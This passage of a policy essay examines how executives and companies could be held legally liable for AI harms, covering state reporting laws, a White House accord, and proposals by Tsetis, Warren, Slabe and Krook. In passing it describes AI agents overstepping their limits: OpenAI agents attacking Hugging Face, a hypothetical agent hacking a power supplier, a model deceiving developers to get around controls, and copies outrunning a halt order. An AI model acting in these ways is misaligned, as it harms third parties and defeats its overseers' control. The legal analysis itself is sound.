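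The laws may matter more as a source of evidence. Large developers in California must give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer accused in a report does not have to receive it. The families suing Mark Zuckerberg lost partly because they could not show what he had done inside the company. A future plaintiff could ask for the quarterly reports and find out which executives were warned and when.

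### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed that by the end of the year each would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, and its executives face none either. Open Magazine's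 *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

The FTC has long treated a company's broken public promises as deceptive, even when no law required the company to make them. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its models when none had, the FTC could sue the company and any executive who had authority over the statement. Lying to federal officials about the audit could be a crime.

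Board reviews could also help shareholders bring oversight claims. If an auditor warns the board of a Delaware company about a serious danger and the directors knowingly ignore it, shareholders have the kind of red flag such a claim needs. Without the review, the directors might never have seen the warning.

### Proposals to penalise executives

Giorgos Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI. Tsetis (2026), in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues that AI executives can make billions from decisions that endanger everyone else while risking nothing personally. He wants consequences for leaders who:

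- know that a system poses serious risks and release it anyway;
- give their safety teams too little money, or ignore their warnings; or
- hide problems from regulators and the public.

Tsetis does not say whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. He says that legal responsibility for his supplements kept him awake and made him look for dangers not on any checklist. This is one executive's account of his own behaviour, but personal penalties are supposed to work in this way.

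Tsetis's proposal is milder than the law he worked under. Supplements are covered by the same Act as John Park's warehouse, so a supplement executive can be convicted without knowing about a violation. But most of what Tsetis proposes for AI depends on an executive's knowledge or concealment. He also overstates the gap when he writes that nothing yet holds AI leaders personally accountable, since laws on fraud, negligence and consumer protection already apply to them.

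His first test would be hard to apply. The leaders of several AI companies have said publicly that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, so almost any release might count as knowingly releasing a risky system. A workable law would have to base liability on whether the risk was unreasonable or whether the executive skipped a required precaution. Hiding a known problem from a regulator is much easier to define.

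Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a broader law in April 2019, the Corporate Executive Accountability Act. It was not about AI. It would have made it a crime for an executive at a company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to negligently permit or fail to prevent certain violations by the company. These were:

- any crime for which the company was convicted or made a deal with prosecutors;
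- a civil violation affecting the health, safety, finances or personal data of at least 1% of the population of the United States or of any state, if a court found the company liable or it settled with a regulator; and
- a repeat violation while the company was already under a court judgment or settlement.

The maximum sentence was a year in prison for a first offence and three years for a second. Congress did not pass the bill.

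Under the proposal, prosecutors could have charged a senior Amazon executive with negligently failing to prevent the violation in the Prime case, even though the FTC's case was civil. Amazon's settlement would have met the second condition because the FTC estimated that 35 million customers were affected, about a tenth of the US population. Prosecutors would still have had to prove the executive's negligence beyond reasonable doubt.

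Under Warren's approach, prosecutors would not have to prove what executives knew, and many cases against senior executives have failed for lack of that proof. A serious drawback is that a company's leaders might refuse to settle even a sensible case if the settlement could expose them to prosecution, which would delay refunds to customers.

Early drafts of California's SB 1047 included a narrower penalty. A chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying with the bill. An honest mistake is not perjury, but opponents said that developers could go to prison. An amendment replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one in August 2024, the month before the veto.

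The main federal bills have focused on information. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, has a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. The FRONTIER Act, introduced later by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require safety reports, incident reports and independent audits. Such rules produce evidence about executives but do not by themselves make anyone personally liable.

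### Slabe's crime of failing to prevent AI harm

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes punishing only the company. Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, wrote it after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He argues that a person who did the same would have committed several crimes, but that no existing offence clearly fits when software does it.

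His model is a British offence under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The AI version would have three parts:

1. The prosecution proves that an AI system caused harm above a level set in the statute. It does not have to prove that the system knew or intended anything.
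2. The prosecution proves that the company developed and deployed the system. Using it inside the company counts as deployment.
3. The company is convicted unless it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

Slabe says this is in substance a negligence offence in which the defendant must prove it was careful. He puts the burden of proof on the company because it holds the evidence. A trial would therefore examine the company's safeguards in public. American defendants would probably challenge this, because the Constitution requires prosecutors to prove every element of a crime. Legislatures may, however, make defendants prove some defences.

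Another solution, developed by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, would treat the AI system as an employee, so that the company would be responsible for the system's conduct under the ordinary American rule of respondeat superior. Slabe objects that a company's precautions would then not affect its guilt, and that a court would have to infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful acts, which could be hard to prove.

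He also rejects strict liability for the main offence, because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express and might deter useful work. He would accept strict liability for simpler failures, such as missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit.

Slabe cites the *Dotterweich* and *Park* cases in support, yet both upheld convictions of individuals. He believes that convicting a company also affects its officers' careers and reputations. That may be true of a chief executive whom the board can dismiss, but a founder who controls the board is less likely to worry about it. Like Slabe's offence, the British fraud offence does not make managers personally liable. A legislature could extend Slabe's offence to officers who consented to the lack of precautions, as many other British laws do.

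His second element also leaves a gap. Many businesses use AI systems that another company developed. If the offence covers only a company that both developed and deployed the system, the developer and the business using it might both escape criminal liability.

### When an AI system does what nobody intended

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a case in which a user gives an AI agent a lawful task and the agent commits a crime to complete it. The agent might hire people through an online job site without telling them what they are helping to do. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, because the user did not intend the crime, the hired workers did not know about it, and the developer did not foresee it.

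Someone can know about a danger without predicting the exact harm, which narrows the gap. A jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dogs killed someone because she had ignored warnings about them, even though she had not ordered the attack. Prosecutors in an AI case would similarly have to look for an earlier human decision, such as ignoring a warning or removing a safeguard, and prove what the executive knew when making it.

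Suppose the heater company assigns an AI agent to cut customers' electricity bills, and the agent breaks into a power supplier's computers and changes the prices. American hacking law generally requires a person to have intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and nobody at the company intended that.

Now suppose that the agent had tried the same thing in a test and a filter had stopped it. An engineer told the chief executive, who ordered staff to remove the filter because it slowed the agent down. That order would be strong evidence of recklessness. If the attack cut off a hospital's power and a patient died, a prosecutor could consider a charge of reckless homicide. But the chief executive would probably still not be guilty of hacking, because that crime requires an intent to break in, and the chief executive only took the risk that the agent would do so.

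Good evidence of an earlier decision therefore solves only part of the problem. Where the existing crime requires intent, a legislature would have to create a new offence for recklessly letting an AI system do the same thing. Krook proposes making it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, and creating separate corporate governance and strict liability offences for developers.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) offers courts a method for tracing an AI system's act back to the people who shaped it. A court would map the developers, users and AI systems involved, then examine the system's apparent goal, what it could predict and what safeguards it had. The safeguards would be evidence of how careful the people behind the system had been. This could help a civil court divide responsibility among several companies. It is less useful for convicting an executive,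 because a system's apparent goal does not prove what the executive wanted.

The evidence may also be hard to obtain. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents whose decisions people cannot interpret and that act at great speed and scale. An investigator may never learn why an agent broke into a computer. But an executive's email ordering staff to remove a filter is ordinary evidence that a jury can understand without knowing how the model works.

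### Which duties could carry a personal penalty

A general duty to keep AI safe would be too vague for a criminal law aimed at individuals, and would leave executives most exposed to being judged by jurors in hindsight. Narrower duties would give executives fairer warning of what is illegal, though some could discourage companies from looking for problems or writing them down.

A law could require the chief executive to sign a safety report certifying that the company ran specified tests, reported the results accurately and disclosed any known contrary results. Each of these statements can be checked. Certifying that the model is "safe" would be much less useful, because executives could say, as the tobacco chiefs did, that they honestly believed it.

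Certification could discourage disclosure, because staff might avoid tests that could produce bad results and companies might promise less in their safety plans. SB 53 already gives companies some reason to promise little, since it penalises a developer for breaking its own plan. A legislature could reduce both problems by specifying the minimum tests and punishing only knowing falsehoods. Even so, experience with certified company accounts suggests that some executives would look for risks the certificate did not cover.

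**Reporting incidents.** New York and Illinois require developers to report an incident within 72 hours, and California within 15 days. All three allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It is not always clear which incidents must be reported. For example, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Slabe cites Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. If specialists are unsure whether an incident must be reported, it would be unfair to imprison a manager for judging it wrongly within three days.

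Personal penalties are most likely to discourage disclosure when they apply to incident reporting, because a report may be the first evidence against the person who files it. A fairer system would fine the company for a late report, without requiring proof of fault, and reserve personal penalties for executives who deliberately hid an incident or told staff to destroy evidence. A promise not to use a prompt and honest report against the manager who filed it would encourage managers to report incidents.

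**Obeying a halt order.** An order to stop using a named model by a certain time leaves little doubt about what the executive must do. The three state laws do not give officials a general power to issue such orders. The EU's Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and fine the provider, but not its executives, for refusing. A legislature could add a personal penalty for an executive who knew about the order and chose to disobey it, much as Britain has done for Ofcom's decisions on children's safety.

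This duty would discourage disclosure less than the other two, because it would punish the executive for disobeying an order and not for anything the company had reported. Some companies might still hide problems to avoid an order. The law would also need a defence for an executive who tried to stop a system and could not, for example because copies were already running on other people's computers.

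A government could misuse the power to halt a model, for instance to silence a chatbot that criticised it, so a company would need a quick way to challenge an order in court. But an AI agent can do a great deal of damage in the hours before a judge rules. The law could require the company to stop the system first and challenge the order afterwards, with compensation if the court found the order unlawful.
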